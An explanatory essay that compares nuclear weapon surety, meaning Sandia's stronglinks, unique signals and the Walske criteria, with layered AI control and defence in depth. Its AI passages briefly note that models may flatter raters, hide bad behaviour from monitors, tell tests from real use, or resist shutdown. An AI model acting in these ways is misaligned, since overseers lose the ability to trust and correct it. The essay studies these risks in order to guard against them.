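# Nuclear weapon surety and independent safeguards for AI control

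## What nuclear weapon surety and AI control each try to ensure

Nuclear weapon surety combines safety, security and use control. It means preventing a weapon from going off by accident, keeping unauthorized people from getting it, and making sure that nobody can use it without authority. AI control, a much younger subject, covers measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend.

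Nuclear weapon surety and AI control share almost no technology, but both have to prevent harms too grave to learn about by trial and error. Both now depend on several safeguards at once because no single one is good enough. A safeguard is any physical, technical or human measure meant to prevent a specified harm, such as a locked switch inside a bomb or a person who checks an AI system's proposed actions before it takes them.

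### Always and never

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* says that a weapon must detonate on its target every time the President authorises it, and at no other time, whatever the cause. The usual shorthand for this aim is "always/never". The Department of Defense, which has custody of a weapon for most of its life, shares responsibility for surety with the Department of Energy, which designs, builds and eventually dismantles the weapon.

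"Always" means reliability, the probability that a weapon performs as its designers and the military intend. The department treats "never" separately, as safety, which depends on how things fail rather than on what must work. A weapon has to be reliable only in the conditions its users expect, including war. It has to be safe in those conditions and also in abnormal environments, such as an aircraft crash, a shipboard fire or a lightning strike, where nobody counts on it to work. It also has to stay safe whether or not anyone is there to intervene, so designers rely mostly on passive measures, which protect without anyone having to act.

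Since no engineer can promise that an event is impossible, the department expresses "never" as limits on probability. A nuclear detonation here means any nuclear release of energy greater than the explosion of four pounds of TNT. In normal conditions, before the weapon has received the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's life. In abnormal environments, the limit is one in a million per credible accident. If the chemical explosive that sets off the nuclear material goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear detonation must also be no more than one in a million.

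The two halves of the requirement conflict. Some weapons contain an insensitive high explosive, which withstands shock and heat far better than conventional high explosive but is heavier and bulkier, and some designs cannot accommodate it. The Department of Defense therefore acknowledges that not every warhead has every available safety feature, though it maintains that all of them meet the numerical limits. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) both worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which supplies the arming, firing and safety systems of American weapons. In *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, they observe that a perfect barrier around the critical parts would make a weapon perfectly safe but also unable to function.

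Besides preventing accidents, surety includes security and use control, which deal with people. The department's standard for physical security has two tenets: deny unauthorised access to weapons, and if someone does get in, do whatever is necessary to regain control immediately. Patrols, sensors, physical obstacles and staff screening all serve these ends. Under the two-person rule, at least two cleared and knowledgeable people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. The department calls the whole arrangement defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that some can fail without causing harm.

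### From separate capsules to sealed weapons

Crews met the "never" half of the requirement for early American weapons simply by keeping a capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon. They inserted it at the last moment, often in the cargo bay of an aircraft on its way to the target. Until then, as Plummer and Greenwood remark, the weapon did not physically exist. The chemical explosive could still go off in a crash, but the casing held nothing that could produce a nuclear detonation, or even significant contamination. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, the capsule was separate, so there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The weapons used against Hiroshima and Nagasaki had followed the same principle. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, recounts that crews assembled both on the island of Tinian shortly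 before use. A green plug that shorted the electrical circuits then kept each bomb safe until someone swapped it for a red plug that completed them.

Assembly took time, and as fear of a surprise first strike grew, the armed services could no longer count on having it. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the core of nuclear material, known as the pit, into the weapon with the explosive. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance and could stand ready on alert, but they were complete bombs at all times, even when the aircraft carrying them crashed. The military still wanted the same assurance against accidental detonation. That assurance had come from leaving a part out of the weapon, a safeguard that fire could not affect. It now had to come from switches and circuits inside the weapon, and several accidents in the 1960s made engineers doubt that they knew how a fire would alter these.

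### AI control and alignment

The AI equivalent of the separate capsule is a limit on capability, which developers have not been willing to accept. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that AI systems of the 2010 level could not cause a catastrophe, so a rule against building anything stronger would be safe. They dismiss the rule as impractical because stronger systems bring such large benefits that many developers would keep building them. Developers therefore face something like the problem of the sealed weapon. The capacity for harm is inside the system whenever it runs, so safety has to come from somewhere else.

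*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in keeping with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment work tries to give the system good aims, largely through training. AI control starts from the possibility that this effort has failed.

Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has two lines of defence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks.) The first works on the model itself, so that it does not pursue misaligned goals. The second works on the system around the model, to prevent severe harm if the first fails. For the second line, the researchers draw on computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted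 insider, like an employee who is already in the building and may have bad intentions. One obvious precaution is to restrict what the AI system can access.

*Position* (2026), a paper on why AI safety requires controllability, distinguishes alignment, which shapes what a system does by default, from controllability, which is whether people with authority can still halt, constrain or redirect the system when its default behaviour is unsafe or in dispute. This distinction offers an answer to a sceptic who might say that a fully aligned system would need no control, so every failure of control is really unfinished alignment. A system might behave well on nearly every occasion and still leave its operators with no means of stopping it on the one occasion that matters, so good behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is controllable.

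That answer would carry less weight if developers could verify a system's aims directly, but at present they cannot. According to Bengio and colleagues, the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Good conduct in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good aims than it looks. *Position* also warns that a badly designed control layer can make a useful system brittle, overcautious or hard to deploy. This concern loosely resembles the "always" requirement for nuclear weapons, because a system controlled so tightly that it does nothing useful is safe but fails at its purpose, as would a bomb whose safety barrier never let it detonate.

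### The usual layers and what developers claim for them

The common kinds of safeguards on AI systems are training, limits on access, monitoring, human review and shutdown. Training is mostly an alignment method and the others are mostly control methods, though developers use them together.

In training, people rate a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs the raters prefer. Human ratings are an imperfect guide, however, and a model can learn to flatter its raters. Developers also attack their own models and train them to withstand the attacks. Access limits can restrict who may use a model, for instance by vetting customers, or what the model itself may access. In sandboxing, operators prevent an AI agent from acting directly on the outside world, which works only for jobs that don't require such actions.

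Operators can monitor a model by filtering its inputs and outputs, examining its internal computations, or reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that training a model on a monitor's verdicts may lead it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. One safeguard can therefore undermine another, a problem that the word "layer" tends to obscure.

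Human review means that a person approves an action before the system takes it. It suits medical or financial decisions better than a chat service with millions of users, where reviewers could not keep up. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than they should. Shutdown comes last, and it can help only if something else detects the problem in time and the system does not resist. In October 2025, Dung and Mai considered it unclear whether current training methods would produce AI systems that resist shutdown.

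Developers know that each of these measures has gaps, so they layer several together, a strategy called defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in planning against misuse. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the International AI Safety Report published in November 2025, found that developers were adopting the strategy to limit the damage when an individual safeguard fails. It described layers in training, safeguards at deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society at large. It concluded that all current techniques have flaws, but that layering them can offer much stronger protection.

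The 2026 edition, published in February, keeps that judgement and adds a comparison with infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each sometimes fail, but together they substantially reduce the risk of infection. By then at least 12 companies had published Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage the risks of their most capable models. Several of these frameworks refer to defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues also reported that developers were increasingly deploying safety-trained models with filters on both inputs and outputs.

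The November update itself gives reasons to read "can offer much stronger protection" as a possibility rather than a guarantee. Sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time, and attacks tailored to each layer could defeat several layers together. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the overall effectiveness of the measures remained uncertain, partly because there were few shared ways to measure it. They also found that the companies' frameworks lacked clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk, so the field has no settled counterpart to the one-in-a-million limit on a nuclear weapon in an accident. The figure for attackers concerns people who try to misuse a model, so it provides little evidence about a model that works against its own operators, which is the problem AI control is meant to address.

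### When layers add up

Both editions illustrate defence in depth with a picture of Swiss cheese, a model that the British psychologist James Reason proposed to explain how complex systems fail. Each slice is a barrier and each hole a weakness in it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they all happen to line up. The image is overused. Ronald Westrum, a safety expert, told an American advisory committee on blood safety in 2000 that he had sat through six speakers in a row showing it.

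The Swiss cheese model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. That fits errors in a hospital and partly fits a bomb in a burning aircraft. It fits less well when an attacker or a misaligned AI system is looking for the holes. Even for accidents, the model does not specify whether the holes in different slices are related.

Dung and Mai put this question in terms of failure modes, by which they mean conditions in which a safeguard has a more than negligible chance of failing to give protection. In their example, safety depends on one technique with a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Suppose ten techniques replace it, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, so that one failure does not change the probability of another, the chance of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together,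 it is 1 in 10. Replacing the single technique with these ten can therefore make harm a hundred million times less likely or ten times more likely, depending only on how their failures are related.

Several imperfect safeguards can add up to strong protection if the conditions that defeat one do not also defeat the others. Counting the safeguards or testing each one separately does not establish this. American nuclear weapons engineers have designed with such shared failures in mind since the late 1960s. In October 2025, Dung and Mai wrote that they knew of no earlier work devoted to the problem for AI safety techniques.

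## Abnormal environments and the idea of assured safety

While crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon, nobody needed to know how likely a bomb was to go off in a crash. Once weapons were sealed with that material inside, the likelihood mattered, and the first response was to estimate it. Carl Carlson, then a young physicist at Sandia, apparently drafted the laboratory's 1959 survey of the problem. He accepted that a weapon kept ready for use could not be absolutely safe, and called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He put the chance of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents.

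Other figures from the period varied enormously. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a Department of Defense study based on the assumption that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The recommended maximum was one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. In a second study, the figure was one in ten million over the lifetime of a weapon kept in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, the figures were one in five per decade for a hydrogen bomb and certainty for an atomic bomb.

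All such calculations depended on what a damaged weapon would do. Plummer and Greenwood describe how engineers in the 1950s used an air gap inside a switch to keep firing signals away from critical parts, and left generous spaces between circuits. They assumed that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon, and that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. They used these assumptions to build large tables of probabilities, then computer models and fault trees (diagrams of how component failures could combine to produce a given outcome). The models dealt with one environment at a time, such as a fire or an impact.

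### Four accidents

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One came down by parachute and landed almost intact, while the other fell free and broke apart on the ground. Sandia's investigators found that the break-up had pulled out safing pins, which a person normally had to remove, and had started the fuzing sequence in both bombs. In the bomb with the parachute, a switch still set to "safe" prevented a detonation. In the other, the impact had turned the switch's indicator to "armed", but the same shock had broken the contacts that carried the current. That bomb was not close to detonating in any case, because a later step in the sequence never began without a parachute.

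Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the Goldsboro accident in a 1969 memo, did not consider it a success, although the switch in the first bomb had worked as intended. He counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb, three of which the accident had damaged or activated. The fourth, the switch, was hardly foolproof, since bombers had flown with such switches enabled because of shorted wires or human error. In 1962, four bombs just unloaded from an aircraft at an overseas base were found with their switches in the armed position. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history of the laboratory's safety work, recounts that one investigator took seven months to trace the cause to a loose nut in the aircraft's wiring. Its author, Bill Stevens, was the investigator's supervisor and later the first head of Sandia's nuclear weapon safety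 department.

Goldsboro also exposed a weakness in the sensing devices that some weapons used as safeguards. These devices operated only when they detected the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery. But a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose, so a device that senses only the fall cannot distinguish an accident from a deliberate drop. According to Donnell, this problem led to the later requirement for a special signal of human intent that an accident would be extremely unlikely to reproduce.

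On 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing over ice at Bunker Hill Air Force Base, Indiana, when the jet blast from the aircraft ahead helped push it off course. Its landing gear struck a concrete electrical box, the aircraft caught fire, and parts of the five weapons burned. Wolfgang (2012) points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that the bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

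Donnell draws from this history the general rule that designers should assume fire, crush, shock and stray electricity may all occur in one accident, together or one after another in the worst possible order. Models of a single environment cannot cover such accidents, and modeling the combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Four stresses can follow one another in 24 different orders, and each can also vary in strength and timing. Sandia did not learn this immediately, however. Stevens does not recall its weapon developers being particularly concerned at the time about how their hardware behaved in accidents.

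Two more crashes made the subject hard to ignore. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the eleven crew members. The chemical explosive in two of the weapons went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. Searchers did not recover another weapon from the sea until 7 April. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. Fire and explosion destroyed all four of its weapons, and removing the contaminated ice, snow and water took four months.

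Neither crash produced a nuclear detonation, but both contaminated another country's territory and drew public attention to weapon safety. The Air Force cut back its airborne-alert flights of nuclear-armed bombers after Palomares and ended them after Thule. This reduced the expected number of accidents but did not establish how a weapon would respond to one. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) lists Goldsboro, Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule as the four accidents that led to change at Sandia.

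### A probability without a unit

By the late 1960s, the usual requirement was that the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure not exceed one in a million. The requirement typically listed the activities it covered, such as storage, transport and handling, but did not specify whether the probability was per weapon, per weapon system, or for the whole stockpile in a year. Weaver adds that some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation given that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. Two agencies could therefore report "one in a million" for the same bomb and mean different things.

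The objection often carries Stevens's name because he recorded it, but he credits it to Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which dealt with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission on nuclear weapons. If the limit applied to each weapon, Walske reasoned, one had to multiply it by the size of the stockpile, then about 10,000 weapons:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻², or about 1 in 100.

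No one in authority could defend a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. When Walske consulted engineers at Sandia, he learned that they had been designing to a limit of one in a million per accident involving one weapon. He suggested separate limits for accidents and everyday conditions, and they settled on a limit for everyday conditions that was a thousand times stricter, or one in a billion. The same multiplication then gives 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 for the stockpile, which Stevens describes as probably acceptable.

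Walske issued the new standards, now called the Walske criteria, on 14 March 1968. They limit the probability that malfunctions of the weapon's own components will cause a premature nuclear detonation when the weapon is receiving no input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. The limits, essentially unchanged today, are 1 in 10⁹ per weapon lifetime in normal environments and 1 in 10⁶ per weapon exposure or accident in abnormal ones. Both apply to a warhead before launch and to a bomb before it receives its pre-arming signal. A looser limit of 1 in 10⁴ applies to a warhead between launch and the final arming signal.

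The criteria classify an environment as normal or abnormal by whether the weapon must stay fully reliable in it, not by severity alone. The violent acceleration of a missile launch is normal for a missile warhead, while a flood in a storage building could be abnormal.

The units are still easy to confuse. The National Security Archive, summarising a 1987 Sandia review, gives the standard as an annual risk of one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, in either environment. This figure follows from Walske's limit for normal environments if weapons last at least ten years. It does not follow from his limit for abnormal environments, which applies per accident, because calculating an annual risk would also require an estimate of the number of accidents per year.

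Walske's letter made the requirement clear but no easier to verify. He expected the standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons, which suggests that he thought existing designs nearly met them. Sandia soon found that it had no good way to tell whether they did.

Part of the problem was how engineers reached such figures. At about the same time, laboratories were calculating the chance of a nuclear detonation if the chemical explosive went off at a single point. For one particular point in a design, the chance was about 1 in 1,000. An explosion was unlikely to start at exactly that point, so analysts could assign that event a chance of, say, 1 in 1,000 too, and multiply the two to get one in a million. Stevens thought a basic weakness of this method was that it tends to hide how errors in the separate estimates compound. If both estimates are too low by a factor of ten,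 the product is too low by a factor of a hundred.

### The burned boards

In July 1968 Sandia set up a nuclear safety department under Stevens. Stan Spray led a small division within it that was assigned to find a new approach to design. One of the division's first projects was to learn how the materials inside a weapon behave in severe conditions. Engineers already had handbooks on materials in ordinary use. The division had what Stevens later called a naive goal of writing a companion handbook for accidents, where a designer could look up what a given part would do in a fire.

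From 1969 to 1971, the division and Sandia's materials specialists tested bare components, such as samples of the plastic coating on copper wire. They then tested components in the form a weapon would contain, including printed circuit boards encased in protective plastic. By early 1972 they had enough evidence to overturn the accepted view. The plastics were good insulators at ordinary temperatures, but when they charred they decomposed irreversibly and their electrical resistance collapsed. Every combination of board and plastic the team tested had a range of temperatures and heating times in which engineers should expect short circuits between electrical paths.

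This undermined both of the old assumptions. Engineers had counted on fire to break circuits, but fire could also create new ones through material meant to insulate them. A short circuit to ground did not reliably disable the weapon either. According to Plummer and Greenwood, it could cause further damage that spread and made the outcome even harder to predict. They say the underlying mistake was relying on an accident to create a safety device, out of charred insulation or melted solder, instead of designing one. The broken contacts at Goldsboro were an accidental safety device of this kind.

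In one test, the team passed a very high current through the ground circuit of an encased board to imitate an electrical fault. When they cut away the plastic, they found that charring and splattered metal had formed conducting paths that were not on any circuit diagram. The board came from the W72, a weapon that had just finished development, and about five units were already on their way to the stockpile. Sandia's managers urged the Department of Energy's predecessor to stop production and recall those units. Engineers then added fuses to the recalled weapons and the rest of the production run to prevent such currents.

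The old safety case relied on fire having a predictable effect on circuits, and a few charred boards were enough to refute that. The tests did not show that a burning weapon was likely to detonate, because a short circuit in the wrong place is only one of several things that would have to happen. The safety department collected its specimens in a "burned board room" and showed them to Sandia's managers and to visitors from the Department of Defense. Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a later tutorial, is still called the "Burned Board" briefing.

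### From odds to predictable behaviour

Stevens's department had reason to think that feeding the new findings into better models would fail. In a project called HOTPOINT, the staff tried to list every way an electrical system could malfunction and become unsafe. To avoid secrecy rules, they used the circuit diagram of a hypothetical electric stove, whose switches were reasonably representative of those in early nuclear weapons. Preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer produced far too many potential failure paths for anyone to examine. A real weapon in a fire would be harder to analyze, since the tests had shown that fire can create paths that are not in the circuit diagram.

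Stevens had also watched safety reviewers study elaborate fault trees that ended in probabilities of one in ten billion or less, which no record of accidents could support. By 1970 he and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site had agreed not to assign any probabilities in their nuclear safety analyses. They still used fault trees to show how failures could combine. In the same period, Stevens did propose probabilistic models for comparing the risks of different operations with nuclear weapons, so that the government could decide where to spend money first.

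Engineers had been asking how a system would behave in a fire. Stevens's alternative for the weapon itself was to ask whether it would behave as they had predicted. Because the behaviour of a system can differ from fire to fire, this approach lets the designer choose a simple response, build parts whose physical properties produce it, and then check whether it occurs. Stevens imagined laying the safety hardware on a table, stating how each item would behave, and inviting sceptics to prove him wrong.

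An example from the space programme shows why he distrusted estimates of how often accidents happen. NASA planned to send plutonium power sources to the Moon and assumed about one aborted mission per 1,000 launches. Gene Blake, a Sandia engineer, thought one in ten was more realistic. Carlson had already argued that such power sources should survive re-entry intact, instead of burning up and dispersing as the existing approach intended. Although nobody had settled the odds of an abort, NASA did protect the power sources it used on Apollo. Apollo 13 then had to abort, and by Stevens's account its power source re-entered and sank in the Pacific without dispersing its plutonium worldwide.

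Sandia calls the corresponding goal in weapons assured safety. Donnell defines a design as having assured safety if it is safe in any accident, including those the designers did not specifically consider. In technical terms, energy that could cause a detonation must stay isolated from the parts essential to detonation until the weapon has become irreversibly unable to work. "Predictable" has a similarly strict definition, "certain to happen based on knowledge and experience", and the knowledge must concern attributes that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify. Brewer explains that engineers can "control" a feature if they can manufacture it repeatably, and "verify" it if they can show that its critical properties meet the requirements.

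### Can a design cover accidents nobody foresaw?

Designers can plan for an accident that nobody has imagined by controlling the order in which parts fail. Suppose that an essential part of the weapon, which Sandia calls a weaklink, always fails permanently at a lower temperature than the barrier that keeps dangerous energy out, including the rugged switch in that barrier, called a stronglink. The barrier then holds in a mild fire, and any fire hot enough to breach it will already have left the weapon unable to detonate. The designers do not need to know how the fire started, how hot it will become or how long it will burn. They need to know only which of the two parts fails first, and they can test that in a furnace.

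The claim holds only if both parts are exposed to the same heat. In the first weapons built on this principle, the part meant to fail early was a capacitor, which was not always close to the switch it backed up. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot in a fire could compromise the switch before the capacitor failed. A second generation followed about ten years later, partly because engineers had thought of accidents that could expose the detonator cables and bypass the switches.

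Designers also have to repeat the reasoning for each kind of stress, because a part that reliably fails in heat may not reliably fail when a weapon is crushed. Weaver writes that a modern weapon typically has at least one weaklink for heat, while Sandia's approach "encourages" others for impact or crush. Where a design has no weaklink for a given stress, its safety in that stress depends on the barrier holding.

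Sandia's engineers differ in how strongly they make this claim. Weaver maintains that a properly built modern design meets the Walske criteria "regardless of the accident type encountered". But he warns that future accidents or studies may reveal gaps in engineers' understanding, and recalls that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe. Brewer, more cautiously, describes assured safety as a way to support the claim that a weapon is safe in the widest possible range of accidents, using the fewest specific assumptions about the environment. This approach still requires some assumptions. He also says that Sandia asserts compliance with the numerical limits on the basis of engineering principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement, because no standard test programme could prove compliance.

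Brewer's version is easier to defend. A good design can cover an unforeseen sequence of events if engineers understand how the heat, force and electricity involved act on its parts. That assurance does not extend to a physical effect they have overlooked, as they once overlooked charred plastic. Brewer's version is still a large improvement on a list of anticipated accidents, and it goes beyond the letter of the Walske criteria, whose limit for abnormal environments applies to those described in each weapon's official documents.

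The accident record adds little support. American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 listed accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. But the early accidents involved weapons with removable capsules, and those of the 1960s involved the switches and circuits that Sandia later found unpredictable. Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the first stronglinks appeared about 25 years earlier, and according to Weaver, only half the stockpile had the modern design in 1990. Most of the 32 accidents therefore involved weapons without that design.

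The absence of accidental detonations is not much better as evidence that those older weapons were safe. A mid-1970s review of the stockpile concluded that, for some abnormal environments, nobody could predict the threshold at which a nuclear detonation became probable for any weapon. Analysts could not even show how unsafe a given weapon was. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials nonetheless took the absence of an accidental detonation as grounds for further study and gradual improvement. Stevens's department had wanted to get away from inferring that a weapon is safe because it has not yet gone off.

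## Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

After Sandia's engineers stopped trying to predict how ordinary wiring would behave in a fire, they needed a weapon whose safety did not depend on that wiring. *Achieving Nuclear Weapon System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972), a working paper by the laboratory's safety staff, described how to design one. The staff wanted safety to depend on a smaller part of the weapon and to require less exact descriptions of possible accidents. They grouped their methods under isolation, inoperability and incompatibility, which remain Sandia's three design principles for nuclear safety.

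Donnell gives the laboratory's definitions. Isolation is "the predictable separation of weapon elements from compatible energy", meaning energy of a kind and strength that could help to set off the weapon. A steel enclosure or a switch that stays off provides isolation. Incompatibility is the use of energy or information "that will not be duplicated inadvertently". For example, Wolfgang says designers should not let 440-volt, three-phase electricity operate a weapon's safety features, because it is a common commercial supply. Inoperability means that parts of the weapon predictably cannot function, for instance because heat has destroyed a component the weapon needs to fire.

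### Why each principle depends on the others

A weapon that has to work can never be completely isolated, and its isolation cannot last through every accident. Plummer and Greenwood point out that any barrier melts or ruptures under enough heat or force. Donnell adds that some energy leaks through even an intact barrier, so designers must decide how much leakage they can accept. They can accept more if the design also uses incompatibility, so that the weapon responds only to a kind of energy that aircraft wiring and power lines do not carry.

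Incompatibility alone protects only the paths that designers have fitted with a lock. A switch may need an extremely unlikely signal to open it, but lightning that enters through a torn casing can bypass the switch. If designers rely only on inoperability, the weapon is unprotected until the essential part fails, and a stray current can arrive without a fire to destroy that part.

A weapon with a removable capsule was inoperable until the capsule, which held its nuclear material, was inserted. In designs from 1952 to 1957, a motor-driven screw inserted the capsule, and Donnell notes that an accident could have run the motor and assembled the weapon. Even this simple safeguard therefore needed a command that an accident could not imitate.

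*Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) arranges the principles in four steps, adapted from Brewer's Sandia colleague Robert Hillaire. Designers first make the weapon incompatible with every form of energy except the intended sequence. Where some part could still respond to unintended energy, they isolate it or make it temporarily inoperable. Since isolation also blocks the energy meant to fire the weapon, they then provide an opening in the barrier that only the correct signal can operate. Finally, they add a part that permanently disables the weapon before any of these features fails.

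Sandia's engineers do not all rank the principles the same way. Wolfgang calls isolation the first among equals because the other two support it. Brewer considers incompatibility dominant because designers must know what energy could operate the weapon before they can tell what to isolate or when the weapon has become inoperable. The difference is mostly one of viewpoint, since Brewer describes the order in which designers have to think and Wolfgang describes the job the finished hardware does.

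### The exclusion region and the stronglink

Designers isolate the parts essential to a detonation by putting them in one space, the exclusion region, and surrounding it with an energy barrier. Weaver describes such barriers as complete Faraday cages, conducting shells that keep electrical energy from reaching the inside. Engineers must be able to predict how the barrier will behave. Brewer rejects thin wire insulation, for example, because vibration can wear through it even in normal use.

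In the 1972 scheme, safety devices interrupt every conductor that enters the region. The weapon stays safe even if an accident has already sent premature signals as far as the barrier. This removes much of the difficulty that defeated the HOTPOINT project, whose staff tried to list every dangerous path through a circuit. Fire can still create new connections in the wiring outside, but engineers no longer have to trace them and need to show only that the barrier and the devices in it will hold.

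Those devices, called stronglinks, form part of the barrier while shut and let energy into the exclusion region when open. In Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* (2013), Marcus Craig, a manager at the laboratory, compares the firing system to a vault whose doors are the stronglinks, each needing its own signal. A weapon typically has two stronglinks.

According to Plummer and Greenwood, a stronglink has four basic elements. A motor or a solenoid (an electromagnet that moves a rod) supplies motion. A mechanism called a discriminator checks whether that motion follows the right pattern. If it does, a third element opens the path for energy. The fourth element indicates the state of the device. The discriminator is needed because motors and solenoids run on simple electrical power, which a damaged aircraft can easily supply. Many of the older "ready/safe" switches had a motor but no discriminator.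 Donnell counts 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error.

Stronglinks are mechanical because engineers can predict how mechanical parts will behave in an accident. The electrical stronglink for the W76-1, a submarine-launched warhead, contained about 250 pieces of 180 different kinds, assembled by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. Craig says that more can go wrong with a system when more goes into it. Every stronglink lies on the path of the firing energy, so a faulty one can make the weapon fail when the President has authorised its use.

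A stronglink should open only after a deliberate action, which it can detect either from a signal that a person sends or from the motion of a real delivery. Goldsboro had shown that motion alone is poor evidence of intent, and some weapons have no delivery motion to detect. The 1972 paper gives the example of a demolition charge, which stays still in use, as in storage, and so has to rely on human signals alone.

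The barrier and its stronglinks cannot protect against accidents in which shock or heat sets off the chemical explosive directly. Brewer distinguishes these from accidents in which energy reaches the detonation system, either from the weapon's own power source or from something like lightning. Protection against the direct kind has to come from the explosive and from the nuclear design, which must meet the separate limit for an explosion that starts at a single point.

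### A signal that accidents are unlikely to produce

The wiring that carries commands to a stronglink runs through an aircraft or a missile, where a crash may connect it to almost any source of power. Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992) judge it impractical to isolate that wiring in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*. Designers therefore assume that stray electricity will reach the stronglink, and they make it extremely unlikely that this electricity will have the form needed to operate it.

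The signal that operates a stronglink, called the unique signal, is a long sequence of two types of event, A and B, such as long and short electrical pulses, or pushes and pulls on a stiff cable. An accident can easily produce any one event, so safety depends entirely on the order. Mueller and colleagues compare the process to a maze with two paths at every junction and no turning back, where a single wrong choice leads to a dead end. In a typical stronglink, steel teeth encode the correct sequence. Each correct event advances the mechanism by one position, and one wrong event locks it with the barrier still shut. Most stronglinks allow only one try.

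The usual length for a single-try device is 24 events. If an accident produced A and B independently and equally often, the chance of its producing a given pattern of that length would be

(1/2)²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 17 million.

Mueller and colleagues warn against relying on this figure, because accidents are not fair coins. The layout of a circuit board or the order of wires in a cable can make one type of event far more common than the other. Suppose that a careless designer chose 23 As followed by one B, and that a fault produced A with a probability of 23/24. The chance of a match would then be

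(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016, or about 1 in 64.

The pattern is just as long, but the fault is some 260,000 times more likely to reproduce it than a fair coin would be.

The remedy is to use equal numbers of As and Bs. If a fault produces A with probability p, its chance of matching such a pattern is p¹²(1 − p)¹², which is greatest when p is one half. Randomness is therefore the worst case for this kind of fault, so designers do not have to assume that accidents are random.

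Equal numbers are not enough, because a loose live wire swinging between two contacts could generate a pattern that alternates between A and B, which also has twelve of each. Designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that A and B are each followed by A about as often as by B. This deals with faults in which each event depends on the one before. For faults with longer regularities, Mueller and colleagues rely more on engineering experience than on proof. They allow no more than four identical events in a row and exclude patterns that are periodic or symmetrical.

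The pattern's length includes a margin in case these rules miss something. An accidental signal was meant to be much less likely than a failure of the stronglink's hardware, for which the target was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Mueller and colleagues estimate that the pattern can tolerate unnoticed weaknesses that make an accidental match 100 to 1,000 times more likely. Even with a 1,000-fold increase, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 17,000.

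Some delivery systems need a stronglink that crews can reset, so a fault can also operate it repeatedly. Mueller and colleagues say such a device can delay an accidental opening but cannot rule it out. They assumed that an electrical fault might keep operating the device as fast as possible for 30 days. If each attempt took ten seconds (an illustrative figure), there would be about 259,000 attempts, and the fault would have roughly a 1.5 per cent chance of producing the correct 24-event pattern. One resettable device used 47 events, which would reduce the chance to about two in a billion at the same speed.

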